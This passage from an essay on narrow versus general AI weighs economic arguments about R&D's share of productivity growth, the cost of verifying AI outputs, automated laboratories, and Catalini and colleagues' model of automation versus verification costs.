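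Narrow systems may still be able to do something transformative. AlphaFold is narrow but strong at its task, and a cheap source of clean energy would change the world, though it wouldn't prevent anyone from building a dangerous AI. Aguirre wants governments to prevent that by limiting computing power and what companies may build. Yudkowsky expects such limits only to delay the problem unless progress in both hardware and software stops worldwide. They disagree mainly about what governments can achieve, and comparing AI systems can't settle that.

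Erdil and Barnett doubt the benefits for a different reason. They argue that even if AI greatly improved research, most of its value would come from doing ordinary work across the economy. They estimate R&D has produced only about 20% of the growth in US labour productivity since 1988. The US spends about 20 times as much on labour in general as on labour in R&D. They also think an AI able to do everything a researcher does could already do most other jobs.

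The 20% figure depends on how economists divide the credit for productivity growth. Erdil and Barnett attribute about half of that growth to capital, such as new machinery, but inventing the machinery took R&D. They reply that even if one generously credits R&D with all the growth in total factor productivity, a given percentage increase in R&D raises output by only about half as much as the same increase in labour. A second objection, which seems stronger, is that productivity figures measure what an economy produces, and a cure for a common cancer would be worth far more to people than it added to output.

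Their argument weakens the case for narrow systems but does not eliminate it. If they are right, an economy that used only narrow AI would miss most of the possible growth. It could still get better medicines, forecasts and reactor controls, but more slowly, because people would have to do the remaining work.

### Whether cheaper checks would help

If narrow systems can't cover many tasks because there is no cheap way to check their results, governments could pay to develop cheaper checks. In its essay, Google DeepMind asks governments to fund automated laboratories, in which robots run experiments with little human help. It mentions a $100 million American network and a British materials facility that cost £81 million. It also acknowledges that such laboratories are expensive and suit only some fields, and that robots can't make cells grow faster.

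The invented numbers used earlier to explain the cost of a success are a rough guide to who would benefit. A guess from the crude system costs 1 cent and is right 1 time in 10,000, while a guess from the better one costs $2 and is right 1 time in 100.

| Cost of a check | Crude system, per success | Better system, per success |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | about $10 million | about $100,000 |
| $10 | about $100,000 | $1,200 |
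| $0.10 | $1,100 | $210 |

Making a test 100 times cheaper greatly reduces costs for both systems, but the system that guesses better still costs about 83 times less per success. The cruder system matches it only when a check costs about a cent, and no laboratory test is likely to be that cheap. So automated laboratories won't let a narrow system succeed the way AlphaZero did, by making huge numbers of guesses.

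Robotic laboratories could also help by building archives. A laboratory that measured the activity of a million enzymes under the same conditions, and published the failures along with the successes, could do for enzyme design what the Protein Data Bank did for structure prediction. Somebody would have to decide to collect the data in a consistent form, even when a measurement is of no immediate use to the people paying for it.

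Formal specifications are a cheaper investment, because once someone has written one, a computer can check any number of programs against it. But general models may gain more from them than narrow systems do, as they did from exact checks in mathematics. Better specifications would probably add more to the tasks narrow systems can do than to the tasks they do better than general models.

There are good reasons to pay for better checks whichever kind of system benefits. Catalini and colleagues model the economy as a race between two costs. The cost of automating a task keeps falling as computing improves, while the cost of verifying the result depends on human time and falls slowly, if at all. They divide work into four zones:

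| | People can afford to verify it | People can't afford to verify it |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap to automate | Safe Industrial Zone | Runaway Risk Zone |
| Hard to automate | Human Artisan Zone | Pure Tacit Zone |

They worry most about the Runaway Risk Zone, where a company can profit by releasing work that nobody has properly checked, while other people bear much of the harm when it goes wrong. They therefore want governments to treat the means of verification as a public good. Their model is theoretical and doesn't measure any real economy, and its assumption that human time limits verification is too pessimistic for some fields. In mathematics, general models already do much of the translation into Lean, and people mainly have to confirm that the formal statement is the right one.

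Catalini and colleagues also warn against using AI to verify AI, because the two may share blind spots. Lu and colleagues found this problem in models acting as judges. Narrow systems could serve as independent checkers, because a physics simulator or a proof kernel makes different mistakes from a language model and can catch errors that a second language model would miss.

Making results easier to check is unlikely, by itself, to keep general models out of this work. Anyone who prefers narrow systems for safety reasons, as Aguirre partly does, would also need limits on how capable and autonomous general models may become. They would also have to accept slower progress on tasks that a narrow system can't complete without a person.
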